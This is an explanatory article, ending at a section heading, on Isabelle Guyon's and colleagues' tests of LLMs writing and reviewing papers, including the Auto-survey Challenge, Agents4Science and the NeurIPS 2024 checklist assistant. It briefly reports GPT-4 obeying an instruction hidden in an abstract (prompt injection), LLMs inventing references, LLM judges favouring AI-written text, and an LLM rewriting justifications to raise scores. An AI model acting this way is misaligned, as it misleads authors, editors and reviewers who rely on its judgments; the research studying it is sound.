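# Isabelle Guyon's experiments with large language models as scientific authors and reviewers

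## Background: peer review, Guyon's competitions and early tests of AI reviewers

Isabelle Guyon is a machine learning researcher known for organising competitions between AI systems. Between 2023 and 2025 she and her colleagues tested how well large language models (LLMs) could write and review scientific papers. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in answer to a prompt. In the first experiment, the *Auto-survey Challenge* of 2023, AI systems had to write survey papers, which summarise existing research on a topic, and then review them. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the second experiment, in which authors at a large conference could have an LLM check their answers to the submission checklist.

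Both experiments concern peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In most fields, journals review full papers and conferences review only abstracts. Computer science conferences review full papers, and many of these papers are not later published in a journal.

### How a large conference judges papers

Much of what follows is set at NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine learning conference. Authors upload an anonymous paper to the website OpenReview. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, and software combines the bids with a measure of how closely each reviewer's past work resembles each submission to match papers with reviewers. Each reviewer then writes a report and scores the paper. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for participants, authors next read and reply to the reports, and a discussion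 with the reviewers follows. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and a few program chairs run the whole process.

These people are volunteers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired the program in 2021, note in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the conference paid none of its more than 9,000 committee members. Many reviewers also have their own papers under review, which gives the organisers some leverage. Since 2025 NeurIPS has been able to withhold the reviews of a late reviewer's own papers, and to reject those papers outright if the reviewer was grossly negligent.

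NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,467 in 2020. By 2025 the main track had 21,575 valid submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The organisers accepted 5,290, or 24.52%, with 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. There were fewer reviewers than papers, and each paper needs several reviews. At ICLR, a comparable conference, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each (ICLR, 2026).

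Recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people. The 2025 chairs had to take more area chairs from self-nomination forms, so more area chairs were new to the job. The chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. Part of the difficulty is that many submissions add to the workload without supplying a reviewer. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, also observe that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of papers.

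*The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a session at NeurIPS in December 2025, describes a "vicious cycle" in which a rising volume of weaker papers exhausts reviewers, their reviews get worse, and editors' control over what gets published weakens. The figures clearly show the growth in volume, but it is harder to establish whether review has become less reliable. The best evidence comes from two occasions on which NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice.

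### The same paper, reviewed twice

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, picked about a tenth of that year's submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the experiment. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, about 26%. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

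To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to all the conference's scores. It treats the score that a reviewer gives a paper as the sum

*score = f + b + e*,

where *f* is the part on which all reviewers of the paper agree, *b* is the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and *e* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that particular paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. So once the organisers have corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores is still personal opinion.

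Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees did not know they were handling duplicates. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Two committees that accepted papers by lottery at the same rate (22.7%) would disagree on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees therefore did clearly better than chance, but they were closer to the lottery than to perfect agreement. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. Agreement was weakest on the top papers. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

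Some of this disagreement is harmless, since many papers are borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that area chairs had marked as borderline, inconsistency fell to 16.0%. There is also not always a right answer. In a survey the same year, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time. Cortes and Lawrence add that reviewers in 2014 were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Scores correlated significantly with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones.

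The two experiments show no visible decline in agreement between committees over seven years in which submissions grew more than fivefold. They are the only direct measurements. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public scores that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust change over time. That estimate may well be low, since the same method gave 21.9% for the NeurIPS 2021 papers that reached a decision, where the real committees disagreed on 26.6%. There is much stronger evidence that peer review is noisy than that it is getting noisier. The correlation between the two committees' average scores in the 2014 experiment was 0.55, which is moderate, so a slide in the 2025 session overstated the noise when it summarized the result as "little correlation between independent committees".

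These results complicate the obvious way to test an AI reviewer, which is to measure how well it predicts human reviewers' scores. Because those scores are half opinion, a system that matched them closely would have learned the reviewers' opinions too.

### Guyon, ChaLearn and Codabench

Guyon, who came to this problem as a designer of tests, is best known as a co-inventor of support vector machines, a method that sorts data into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. The biography for a 2023 lecture by Guyon, Rachmat and Khuong lists her as a professor of artificial intelligence at Université Paris-Saclay and a director of research at Google, which she had recently joined. She was also president of ChaLearn, a non-profit that organises machine learning competitions. As general chair of NeurIPS in 2017, she launched its competition track, and as a board member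 she pushed for the track on datasets and benchmarks that began in 2021.

A benchmark competition works roughly like an exam. The organisers define a task, collect data for it and fix a scoring rule before anyone enters. Participants submit their systems or the systems' answers, and the organisers score every entry in the same way, usually on data that the participants have never seen, and publish a ranking. This makes the results comparable. Researchers who test their own methods choose their own data and measures, and can easily choose ones that favour those methods. *The Science Behind the Contests*, by Pavão, Guyon and Viegas, brings together much of the practical knowledge about running competitions well, collected from dozens of organisers.

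Codabench is a website for running contests. Organisers set up a task, participants upload their entries, and the platform sends each entry to a computer that processes it and returns the result. It can also be used for other purposes, such as the 2024 checklist experiment, in which authors uploaded draft papers and received comments on them.

All of this depends on having a scoring rule. For a task like recognising animals in photographs, people can label the photographs beforehand and count the right answers. A scientific paper or review has no such label. Yet in 2023 Guyon and her colleagues planned a simulated journal in which AI systems would write and review the papers. Human editors would accept or reject the papers, and the AI authors and reviewers would learn from those decisions.

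The same few people recur in the work that followed. Thanh Gia Hieu Khuong and Benedictus Kent Rachmat are the named authors of the Auto-survey paper, which came out of an internship that Guyon supervised; she is not listed as an author. Ihsan Ullah and Zhen Xu joined them for the checklist experiment. Guyon co-authored that paper, as did Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies peer review and has run many experiments on it at conferences. In 2026 Shah was scientific integrity chair of ICML, another large machine learning conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers that year because reviewers linked to those papers had broken its rules on the use of LLMs.

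### GPT-4 as a reviewer in 2023

Shah had studied LLMs as reviewers before the collaboration on the checklist. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, on three tasks. In a pilot, they had found that a specific request, such as to look for errors, got more useful answers than a request to write a review.

Liu and Shah first wrote 13 short computer science papers and planted one error in each. Some errors were mathematical, such as a wrong conclusion about convergence, and others were in reasoning about data. GPT-4 found the error in 7 of the 13 papers, a rate Liu and Shah consider comparable to that of human reviewers in earlier studies. The eight other models they tried, including Google's Bard, found none. But they asked for three answers to each of three prompts and counted an error as found if any of the nine answers caught it, and GPT-4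 sometimes flagged a sound passage as wrong. The six papers whose errors GPT-4 missed did not include a full proof, so there was no faulty step to find, and detecting the error required outside knowledge that the claim was false.

Liu and Shah next gave GPT-4 a more clerical task, checking answers on the checklist that NeurIPS authors must complete about matters such as reproducibility and ethics. They took 119 items marked "Yes" in the checklists of 15 papers, worked out the correct answers by hand, and gave GPT-4 the relevant parts of each paper. GPT-4 was right 86.6% of the time. The authors' answers were right equally often, so accepting every "Yes" would have scored just as well. GPT-4's 75% success rate at disputing wrong answers is a more useful measure. Half of its errors came on questions that the text alone could not settle, such as those that depended on a figure.

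Liu and Shah then tested whether GPT-4 could choose the better of two papers, the task closest to what a selective conference does. They wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one was clearly superior, sometimes because it was the same abstract with an extra result. GPT-4 chose wrongly in 6 of the 10, no better than chance. Grand language in the weaker abstract misled it in one pair, and the name of an algorithm misled it in another. In a third, it followed an instruction hidden in an abstract, a trick called prompt injection.

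All these samples are small, and the short papers were much simpler than real ones. Results were less consistent with full-length papers. The checklist paper by Goldberg and colleagues describes a test in which Shah gave GPT-4 three complete papers with planted errors. It found one error reliably, another occasionally, and the third never. These results are for a 2023 model and don't measure the abilities of current systems. The method is still useful, as is the finding that GPT-4 helped somewhat when it had a specific thing to check but not when it had to judge which work was better. That difference is probably a large part of why the team later chose a checklist for its first trial with real authors.

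### Why ratings of reviews are a weak yardstick

Most early studies of AI reviewers instead had the model write a complete review and asked people, often the paper's authors, how good it was. Shah's group had reason to distrust this measure, even though authors know their papers best.

For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) collected 24,638 ratings of NeurIPS 2022 reviews from authors, reviewers and area chairs. They also ran a randomized experiment, for which they padded ten reviews by hand with material of no value. For example, they repeated the summary under other headings, copied in the paper's abstract, and spelled out in sentences what the reviewer had already selected from a menu. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 evaluators, none of whom had handled the paper, was randomly assigned the original or padded version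 of one review and scored its quality from 1 to 7.

The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. If one rating of each version of the same review is picked at random, the padded version has the higher rating 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Evaluators with no preference would produce 50%. Padding raised scores most when evaluators judged whether the review covered everything it should, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded versions covered nothing new.

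Authors were also biased towards reviews that recommended accepting their papers. The researchers compared pairs of reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and that outsiders had rated about equally, but that made opposite recommendations. Authors rated the review recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. The study was limited because its participants were volunteers who knew that it was an experiment, and nothing depended on their ratings. Higher stakes might have made them more careful, but might also have made them less honest.

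The length result is the more worrying one for AI reviewers, because an LLM can produce any amount of fluent, well-organised text at almost no cost. Human readers could then rate a review highly for little more than looking thorough. Shah's answer is to test directly whether reviewers catch errors, which is one of the purposes of peer review. When researchers plant an error themselves, they can check whether the reviewer found it, regardless of how well the review is written. However, somebody has to make the flawed papers, and a planted error may be easier or harder to find than the ones scientists make by accident.

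## The Auto-survey Challenge of 2023

### From a journal to a competition

Guyon and colleagues hoped their simulated journal would help people acquire academic knowledge faster in any discipline. Its AI authors and reviewers would learn from human editors' decisions. In their 2023 lecture, they described an editor who would begin by issuing a call for papers as a prompt to an AI system, then use both the AI reviews and their own judgement to choose what to publish.

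The team started with a smaller project, a competition at the AutoML Conference in September 2023. (AutoML is the automation of machine learning.) Participants submitted programs that wrote and reviewed survey papers. They received scores and could then improve their programs by hand, so the competition did not include the journal's automatic learning. Survey papers were a sensible place to begin because writing one requires no new experiments, so a system that only produces text can at least attempt it.

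### The tasks and the rules

In *Auto-survey Challenge*, Khuong and Rachmat describe how they tried to match the prompts to real surveys. They took human-written surveys from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and had a language model write an instruction that could have produced each one. This gave them 80 prompts, based on papers from 22 fields, including medicine, geology, law and linguistics. One prompt was for an overview of how computer science courses use writing assignments. Another was for a survey of social media's effects on mental health, covering depression, anxiety and self-esteem.

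In the AI-Author task, a participant's system received a prompt and had to return a survey of at most 2,000 words, references included. In the AI-Reviewer task, it received survey papers and had to score them, with reasons, on five criteria:

- Relevance: does the content match the prompt?
- Contribution: how fully does the survey cover its topic?
- Soundness: are the facts accurate, and do authoritative references support them?
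- Clarity: are the language, structure and explanations easy to follow?
- Responsibility: does the paper respect ethical considerations and moral values?

The competition had three phases. In the first, participants commented on the protocol. In the development phase, they could upload code up to five times a day, and the platform ran and scored it automatically. Their systems could search the internet. For the final phase, the organisers planned to run each participant's last submission once, on new prompts, and have a human jury evaluate the results.

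The organisers built the AI-Referee-Reviewer to score the AI-Author entries automatically, and it also served as a baseline for the AI-Reviewer task. To measure relevance, it converted each paper and its prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The closer the two embeddings were, the higher the paper's relevance score. For clarity and responsibility, it relied on existing software, including Perspective, a Google tool that detects abusive language. At least part of the contribution score came from a language model.

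### Contrastive evaluation

The organisers also had to score the AI reviewers. Nobody had reviewed these papers, so they could not compare the AI reviewers with human ones. Instead, they had a language model paraphrase the human-written survey behind each prompt into a deliberately good version and a deliberately bad one. They then used contrastive evaluation, in which a reviewer's result for each criterion is the share of pairs where it scores the good version higher.

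Suppose a reviewer scores four pairs of papers for soundness on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are invented:

| Pair | Good version | Bad version | Difference | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | Yes |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | No |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 | Yes |

The reviewer gets three pairs out of four right, a contrastive score of 0.75. A reviewer that guessed at random would average 0.5, but with only four pairs it would get at least three right 31% of the time, so a real test needs many more pairs.

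Contrastive evaluation has an advantage over matching human scores because a reviewer's general leniency doesn't affect the result. If this reviewer took 0.2 off every score, all four differences would stay the same. In the model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS scores, this leniency is the term *b*, which cancels when the same reviewer scores both versions. The organisers also know which version should win, because they asked for it to be better. However, the share of correct pairs ignores the size of each difference, so the narrow win on pair B counts as much as the wide one on pair A.

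### ChatGPT as author

The organisers tried two baselines in the AI-Author task. One passed each prompt to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The other, the "dummy", ignored the prompt and returned a random paper by human authors. The AI-Referee-Reviewer gave ChatGPT a score of 0.50 (±0.06) and the dummy 0.15 (±0.07).

The comparison shows that GPT-3.5 could stay on topic and write coherently, a fairly low bar even in 2023. It does not show that ChatGPT wrote better surveys than people did. The dummy baseline used human papers that were off topic by design, with titles, abstracts and citations unrelated to the prompts, so it scored far lower on relevance. The two baselines were close on clarity, and the human papers were slightly ahead on soundness, so irrelevance must have lowered the dummy's total considerably.

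ChatGPT also led on responsibility, which Khuong and Rachmat attribute to the model being polite by default. The contribution scores are harder to interpret. They depended partly on how well the abstract summarised the text, and ChatGPT's papers got very high marks for this, but Khuong and Rachmat acknowledge that the language model giving the marks was judging its own work. The scores also depended on coverage, which the organisers measured by how closely a paper's references matched those of the original human survey. Both baselines did badly on coverage.

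The organisers could have made a more informative comparison by also scoring the human survey behind each prompt, which they already had. The human survey would have had an unfair advantage on relevance, because the prompt came from it, and on coverage, because its references were the standard. But the organisers could still have compared the clarity and soundness of human and machine writing on the same topic.

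### ChatGPT as reviewer

For the AI-Reviewer task, the organisers compared three baselines on 270 good and bad versions of papers: a program that gave random scores, ChatGPT, and the AI-Referee-Reviewer. The random program scored around 0.5, as expected. ChatGPT judged relevance fairly well but did poorly on the other four criteria because it was too generous to the bad papers.

As a reviewer, ChatGPT did worst on soundness. The bad versions of the papers contained references that ChatGPT had made up, and the good versions cited real work. When the organisers asked whether citations from reliable sources supported a paper's information, ChatGPT rated the invented references as highly as the real ones, or higher. This is not very surprising, because a made-up reference can have a plausible title, journal and year, and a reviewer that works from the text alone, without looking references up,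 cannot tell it from a real one.

The AI-Referee-Reviewer did best of the three, and Khuong and Rachmat set it as the target for participants to beat. It was particularly good at judging relevance, but Khuong and Rachmat thought contribution and soundness needed the most further work. This also weakens the AI-Author result, because the AI-Referee-Reviewer had produced the AI-Author's scores. Relevance was the criterion the organisers could measure best, and also the one on which the dummy was bound to fail.

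The test papers were also artificial. A language model wrote the bad versions on request, so their faults may be more obvious than those of a weak paper by someone doing their best. The test can rule out a reviewer that isn't ready for real papers, but one that passes might still be unable to choose between two honest submissions of similar quality, which is most of what a selective conference needs. Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 did no better than chance at choosing the better of two abstracts.

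The human jury was supposed to supply the missing check. When Khuong and Rachmat wrote their paper, the competition was under way and had received "a few submissions". Lisheng Sun-Hosoya, who later worked with them on a follow-up, gave a *Hands-on Tutorial on the LLM-based Auto-Survey Competition* (Sun-Hosoya, 2023) at the AutoML Conference to help people enter. Two days later Sun-Hosoya spoke in the session recorded as *Competition Reports* (Hutter, McGough and colleagues, 2023), and may have presented early results there. The organisers appear never to have published a final ranking or the jury's scores, so the public results are those of their own baselines, scored by their own software.

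### RelevAI-Reviewer: more data for the easiest criterion

The team next studied relevance alone, with far more data, in *RelevAI-Reviewer* (Couto, Ho et al., 2024), a project from a master's class at Université Paris-Saclay. The co-authors include Khuong, Rachmat, Ullah and Sun-Hosoya. Guyon is not a co-author, but they thank her in the acknowledgements for setting up the class and for her suggestions.

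The dataset has 25,164 prompts, each with four candidate papers that a system must rank by relevance. The most relevant is the paper from which GPT-3.5 wrote the prompt, followed by a paper that the first one cites, a random paper from the same field, and a random paper from a different field. For each candidate, the system receives the title, the abstract and a "related work" section, which GPT-3.5 often had to write because the original was not available.

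Couto and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of items:

*τ = (C − D) / (C + D)*,

where *C* is the number of pairs in the right order and *D* the number in the wrong order. Four papers make six pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and a ranking with a single pair the wrong way round scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

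The simplest method followed the Auto-survey Challenge. It computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the paper, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and sorted papers into four classes by fixed cut-offs. It reached a tau of 0.774, slightly better than a support vector machine at 0.761. BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is tiny by today's standards, reached 0.893 after training on about 80,000 prompt-and-paper pairs. Ignoring ties, these scores mean that BERT put about 95% of pairs in the right order, compared with 89% for cosine similarity.

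The 0.893 comes from a version with "one-hot" labels, which treat the four levels of relevance as unrelated categories. If this version puts two papers for the same prompt in the same category, it can't rank one above the other. Couto and colleagues got a better result, 0.928, with "thermometer" labels. With these, the model makes three yes-or-no predictions about whether a paper is above the lowest level, above the second lowest, and at the top. The sum of these predictions is used to rank the papers. BERT needed surprisingly little data, and its results began to level off at around 5,000 training examples.

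The labels came from citations and fields rather than from people who read and ranked the papers, so the result measures relevance judgment only as well as those labels do. As Couto and colleagues note, a paper that the original authors didn't cite may be more relevant than one they did, and two papers can be equally relevant. The paper with the top label is also easy to identify, because GPT-3.5 wrote each prompt from that paper's title and abstract. Even plain cosine similarity identified these papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications) of 0.943 out of 1.

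Their own example shows how odd the task can be. The prompt asks for a survey of belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories "in a nationally representative sample of internet users". The last phrase comes from the title of the top-ranked paper, which appears to report a survey of the public rather than being a survey paper. The paper from the same field is about subsidies on pharmaceutical e-commerce platforms, and the one from another field is about online teaching. Neither has much to do with conspiracy theories, so there is little reason to rank one above the other. BERT learned the dataset's rules well, but an editor deciding whether a submission fits a call for papers has a different and harder job.

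### AI survey writing in 2026

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran the comparison that the Auto-survey Challenge lacked, in which experts judged human and AI surveys on the same topic. They took topics from well-cited surveys about AI and recruited 105 judges who had written papers in the field. Each judge saw two anonymous drafts on a topic they knew and chose the better one on five measures, including which they would rather have as a starting point for research. This produced about 3,000 judgements.

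AI systems won 208 of the 904 decisive matches against human drafts, or 23.0%. The best system, GPT-5.2, had an overall rating of 1,449 against 1,669 for the human drafts, on a scale borrowed from chess. On the usual version of that scale, a player rated that far below an opponent would win about 22% of the time. GPT-5.2 was nearly level with people at supporting claims with citations (1,537 against 1,566), where GPT-3.5 had been very weak. It was much further behind in organising the material and suggesting research directions. Experts found that AI drafts often read like efficient bibliographies. Stronger models have since come out, so the gap may well be smaller now.

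Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an LLM could replace the experts by giving 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model. The experts had ranked the human drafts first among the ten sources, but Qwen3 ranked them eighth, with a rating of 310 against 2,490 for GPT-5.2. A second AI judge would not have exposed the problem, because Qwen3 and another LLM agreed on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, while Qwen3 agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Both models were evidently biased toward AI-written text. If a much newer model can be this wrong about human and machine writing, the self-graded part of ChatGPT's 0.50 deserves little weight.

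Zhao and colleagues at least partly corrected the bias by giving the judge similar comparisons that experts had already decided, along with research suggestions from human drafts. The correlation between the judge's overall ranking and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792.

*LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for AI authors. The LiRA system splits the writing of a survey among several agents, which are LLMs with separate instructions and roles. One drafts an outline, others write the subsections, and an editor edits the full text for flow. A reviewer agent checks the intermediate drafts and can send them back up to three times. This is a small version of the journal idea, with an AI reviewer instead of a human editor and rewriting instead of training. Replacing the reviewer with a small open model hardly changed the scores, so it is unclear how much the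 reviewing adds.

LiRA runs on GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024. On a 0-to-1 measure of citation quality, it scored 0.76 for computer science surveys and 0.73 for surveys from a wider range of subjects. The same model with a single prompt scored 0.14 and 0.06, partly because LiRA's agents cite papers by their full titles, which makes it easier to match each citation to a real source. Go and colleagues also removed any invented titles before scoring, so these figures don't show how often LiRA invented references.

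Three experts who compared LiRA with human surveys on 30 samples preferred LiRA. They saw only a title, an outline and a short passage of each survey, which may explain why their preference seems to contradict LitReview Arena. LiRA had also received the human survey's reference list, so it did not have to find or select the literature. When Go and colleagues had a search tool find the references instead, most scores barely changed, though coverage fell slightly. The two studies suggest that AI systems can write good passages from given sources but have more trouble deciding how a whole field fits together.

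### Agents4Science: AI authors and AI reviewers at a real conference

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, is probably the closest anyone has come to the journal that Guyon and colleagues imagined. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report that they required every paper to have an AI system as first author and allowed human co-authors. The papers reported original research in any science, which is much harder to produce than a 2,000-word survey.

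The conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed every complete submission on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers, who did have the AI reviews, then accepted 48 papers. As in the imagined journal, people made the final decisions with access to AI reviews. Those decisions were not used to train the authors or the reviewers.

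Leniency was again a problem, at least with Gemini. Its average score was 4.23, against 3.0 for Claude and 2.30 for GPT-5, even though the organisers had tuned the reviewers' shared instructions on past ICLR papers and scores. On the papers that experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by 2.73 points on average, more than half the range of the scale, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only their favourable results. The AI reviewers caught some real errors, such as a statistic that differed between a paper's text and its table. But no human expert reviewed the 174 papers that scored below 4, so there is no evidence from the conference on how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away.

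Invented references were also still common. The organisers' program searched the web for every reference and flagged those it could not find. Only 111 of the 253 papers, about 44%, had none flagged. Some of the flagged references may be real but hard to find online. Even so, this simple search could catch invented references, which ChatGPT could not do as a reviewer in 2023. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors still need to check their references carefully. Accepted papers also had more human help. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers.

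## The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant: how it worked and what authors did with it

The Auto-survey Challenge required AI systems to write and judge whole papers. For the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Guyon, Shah and their colleagues gave an LLM the narrower job of checking a form that authors attach to their submissions.

### The checklist

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and required a statement on broader impacts in 2020. The program chairs built on both to create the NeurIPS Paper Checklist, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021). The 2024 version had 15 questions. Authors answer each one with Yes, No or NA (not applicable) and add a justification, a short text explaining the answer. Three of the questions, slightly simplified, are:

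- Limitations: does the paper discuss the limitations of the work?
- Statistical significance: does the paper report error bars or other suitable information about the statistical significance of the experiments?
- Licences: does the paper credit the owners of the code, data and models it uses, and does it state and respect their licences?

Most of the questions are about whether a paper reports something, not how good the research is. Beygelzimer and colleagues stressed that No is an acceptable answer in some cases, and that reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations. Under the current instructions, reproduced in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist, and reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation. Authors therefore have a reason to fill it in properly, but also to make their answers look good.

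### How the assistant worked

Authors uploaded a PDF of their draft to Codabench, where software extracted the text and the checklist and sent GPT-4 a separate request for each of the 15 checklist questions. Each request contained the question, the official guidelines for answering it, the author's answer and justification, and the full paper with its appendices. GPT-4 had to look for discrepancies between the answer and the paper, suggest specific improvements, and end with a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor issues or 0 for critical ones.

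The team tuned these instructions on about a dozen papers, some with errors they had planted in the checklist. They expected GPT-4 to be too strict, vague and wordy, so they told it to use the 0 score sparingly and to focus on significant improvements. They also chose to show authors the same orange label, "needs improvement", for scores of 0.5 and 0. A score of 1 produced a green label, meaning no significant concerns. Using one label for both lower scores softened the harshest verdicts, but an author who fixed a critical problem and left a minor one would still see orange.

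Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the assistant's output with the licence question. An author had answered Yes and explained that the paper used and cited two algorithms for assigning reviewers, TPMS and PeerReview4All. GPT-4 first commented that this justification was consistent with the paper, then pointed out that the text did not mention the algorithms' licences or terms of use. This was a fair point, because the question covers licences and the author had only addressed credit.

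The assistant could read only a paper's text, not its figures or linked code, so it sometimes asked for information that the authors had supplied there. If a paper was longer than 15,000 words, the assistant warned the author and read only the first 15,000, so it could miss details in an appendix.

GPT-4 can give different answers to the same input, so the team ran the same papers through the assistant repeatedly. For 14 of the 15 questions, scores varied significantly less between runs on one paper than between papers. For the question on research ethics, scores varied about as much between runs as between papers.

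### Why only authors saw the comments

The team did not show the assistant's output to reviewers or anyone else who decided on papers. They considered this a low-risk way to start, since an author can ignore a wrong comment, while a reviewer might hold it against the paper. They also worried that an LLM could be biased against unconventional or interdisciplinary research. A later test, in which a second LLM rewrote the justifications to get better scores, gave them another reason not to use the assistant to judge papers.

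Using the assistant carried some risk for authors, because their unpublished papers went to an outside company's servers. In its call for participants, NeurIPS advised anyone worried about their paper's security not to take part.

### Who took part, and what the assistant told them

The assistant received 539 registrations and 234 submissions, which covered 184 distinct papers because some authors submitted more than once. After using it, 63 people completed an optional survey, some more than once, for a total of 78 responses. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a 2025 Peer Review Congress abstract by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, reports that the conference received 17,491 submissions. The assistant therefore handled about 1% as many papers as the conference did.

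Every submission received between 8 and 13 orange labels out of 15, and more than half received at least 12, so the labels did little to distinguish careful checklists from careless ones. Many of the green labels were for questions on theory, human subjects and risks to participants, where authors had correctly answered NA. A paper may therefore have received more green labels than most simply because fewer questions applied to it.

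The written comments contained more information, perhaps too much. The team used GPT-4 to extract the main points from the assistant's comments and checked the results by hand on ten papers. Each question usually drew four to six points, or roughly 60 to 90 for a whole checklist. Some were specific, such as requests for the settings of an optimiser (the procedure that trains a model) or for a method's running time, but general advice was the most common type on every question. The comments also strayed from the questions. For example, GPT-4 brought up reproducibility under the ethics question and often raised anonymity under the question about access to code and data.

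### What authors thought of it

Authors rated four statements before and after using the assistant. Of the 63 people who answered both surveys, about 70% said afterwards that the feedback was useful, 70% planned to change their paper or checklist, and 67% were keen to use LLMs this way again. Goldberg and colleagues report a statistically significant majority in agreement with every statement except the fourth, which was that the feedback was accurate.

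The same people had expected more from the assistant before they used it. Positive answers about its usefulness fell by 20 percentage points after use, and enthusiasm about future use fell by 23 points. In the Peer Review Congress abstract, there are 65 respondents instead of 63, of whom 59 expected the assistant to be useful and 46 found it useful, which is also a drop of 20 points.

Of the 78 survey responses, 52 mentioned problems. Twenty of these cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. Authors often complained that the assistant had asked for something that was already in the paper. One author reported that it had treated a "thought experiment" as a real one and asked for more detail about the setup. In another case, it treated the research as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability", which concerns how well people can understand an AI model.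 Five authors thought the advice was good but had no room for it within the page limit. Three said they resubmitted an unchanged paper and received different feedback.

These comments show which errors occurred but not how often, because the survey did not ask about individual questions. An author who complained of inaccuracy might have found one bad comment or dozens. The ratings of usefulness are also hard to interpret, because people in Shah's earlier experiment rated padded reviews more highly.

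### What changed between drafts

In the survey, authors described specific changes in 35 responses. The most common change, in 14 responses, was to improve the justifications in the checklist. Authors mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing resources to the paper in 6 responses. Two authors had found an answer they needed to correct.

The team could also compare drafts directly in 40 cases where an author submitted the same paper more than once. Between the first and second submissions, authors changed at least one justification in 39 cases and at least one answer in 22. One of those 22 had started with a checklist full of "TODO" entries. The others changed between one and three answers, usually just one. Five authors changed NA to Yes on the documentation of new datasets, code or models, and three changed No to Yes on error bars. (The Peer Review Congress abstract says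 that authors changed their *answers* in 39 of the 40 cases, but in the full paper this is the number for justifications.)

Authors changed their justifications much more extensively. Of the 39 who revised them, 35 changed more than six, and over half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. Authors may have added experiments or explanations to the paper and referred to them in the justifications, or they may have described the same paper at greater length. The current instructions ask for only one or two sentences, so a longer justification isn't necessarily better.

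Goldberg and colleagues also looked at whether the assistant's assessments changed between the two submissions:

| What the author changed for a question | Better | Worse | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 12% | 81% |
| The justification | 13% | 5% | 82% |
| The answer | 15% | 2% | 83% |

Editing seems to have helped a little. When authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, the assessment was more likely to get worse than better, and when they edited either one, it was more likely to get better than worse. But assessments changed about as often without an edit as with one. Some of the changes in the first row may be due to revisions elsewhere in the paper, and others to GPT-4's randomness. The sample is also small, and Goldberg and colleagues describe these results only as some evidence that the assistant responded to authors' changes. Even if it did, a better assessment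 might only mean that the author had written a more persuasive justification.

### Why this does not show that papers improved

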